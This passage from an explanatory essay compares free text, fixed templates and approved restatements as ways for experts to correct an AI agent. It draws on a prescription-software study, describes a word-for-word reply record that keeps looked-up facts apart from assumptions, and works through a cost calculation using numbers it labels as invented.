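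Two changes to the Massachusetts software seemed to help. The designers added "as directed" to the frequency menu so that prescribers could point to the box instead of leaving a false value selected. After about five months, this reduced contradictions by roughly 195 a month in samples of about 10,000 prescriptions. A pop-up reminder that the two parts should agree reduced them by about 145. There was no control group, and most of the contradictions remained.

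A correction form needs a similar option, such as "see message", for anything that doesn't fit a field. It also needs a rule for whether the agent follows the original message or the restatement. The approved restatement is the better choice, because the expert has seen its consequences. If someone edits the restatement, the system should compare it with the original message and ask about any conflict. SNOMED International's guidance bars free text that negates a code for a similar reason.

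A visible conflict can even be useful. Turchin and colleagues cite research in which contradictory prescriptions for warfarin, a blood thinner, may have been associated with fewer serious bleeds. They suggest that pharmacists who noticed the contradiction may have been more likely to talk to the patient.

### A restatement that loses the reason

Models can change the meaning of a text when they put it into a fixed form, as the CNL-P converter did with an instruction about health tips. An expert is less likely to notice that the model has dropped the reason for a rule than that it has reversed a command, because the rule still works on the cases in front of the expert. Suppose a patient receives a new kidney and no longer needs dialysis, but an old record still lists it. A rule without the reason would keep a false reading of 7.8 from this patient. An agent that knows why dialysis matters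 has grounds to check whether the patient is still having it.

The "Reason" field helps, but the system writes it too, and may turn "can really run that high" into a weaker or stronger claim. The agent that Zhang and colleagues designed therefore stores every user reply word for word, in records it can add to but not rewrite. A separate summary, which the agent can revise, links each entry to the reply or tool result that supports it. These links also help separate facts the agent looked up from things the user asked for. For instance, finding a larger shirt in stock doesn't show that a customer wants to exchange for it. In the potassium form, the links would show the specialist that "kidney failure" came from a reply and "later batches" from an assumption.

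### What each method might cost

A rough calculation with invented numbers can show when the extra steps are worthwhile. Suppose a lost or misread objection causes 100 units of harm and repair work.

- Free text costs 1 unit to write, and the model misreads it 15% of the time.
- A template costs 4 units to fill in. It cannot hold 25% of objections, which are lost, and the model misreads 3% of the rest.
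- Free text with a restatement costs 3 units in all, including the questions and the approval. The expert catches 70% of the misreadings.

The expected costs are

free text: 1 + 0.15 × 100 = 16,

template: 4 + 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 0.03 × 100 = 31.25,

restatement: 3 + 0.15 × 0.30 × 100 = 7.5.

The template comes last even though the model almost never misreads it, because 25 of its 31.25 units come from objections that it can't hold. Let *u* be the share of such objections. The template beats free text if

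4 + 100u + 3(1 − u) < 16,

which gives u < 9/97, or about 9%. Rimay, the controlled language for financial requirements, could not express 12% of the requirements in its test. With that share, the template would cost about 18.6 and still lose to free text.

This result depends on the assumption that an objection that doesn't fit is lost. If the expert could give up on the template and write free text instead, the template would cost

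4 + 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (1 + 15) = 10.25.

That is better than free text alone, so a template with a text box for everything else is a reasonable second choice.

For the restatement, let *c* be the share of misreadings that the expert catches. It beats free text if

3 + 15(1 − c) < 16,

which gives c > 2/15, or about 13%. An expert who catches 70% of misreadings when they read the restatement, and none when they don't, would have to read only about one in five for the method to pay.

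The restatement may also introduce new errors. If it spoils a share *d* of the corrections the model would otherwise have followed correctly, and the expert notices none of these errors, it adds 85*d* to the cost, and restating is no longer worthwhile once *d* reaches 10%.

The stakes matter too. If a misreading costs L instead of 100, the restatement is cheaper than free text only when

3 + 0.045L < 1 + 0.15L,

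which means that L must be above about 19. Deleting a true reading from a patient in danger is far beyond that. If the specialist only wants a column heading respelled, the agent should just change it, since a wrong guess would take a moment to put right.
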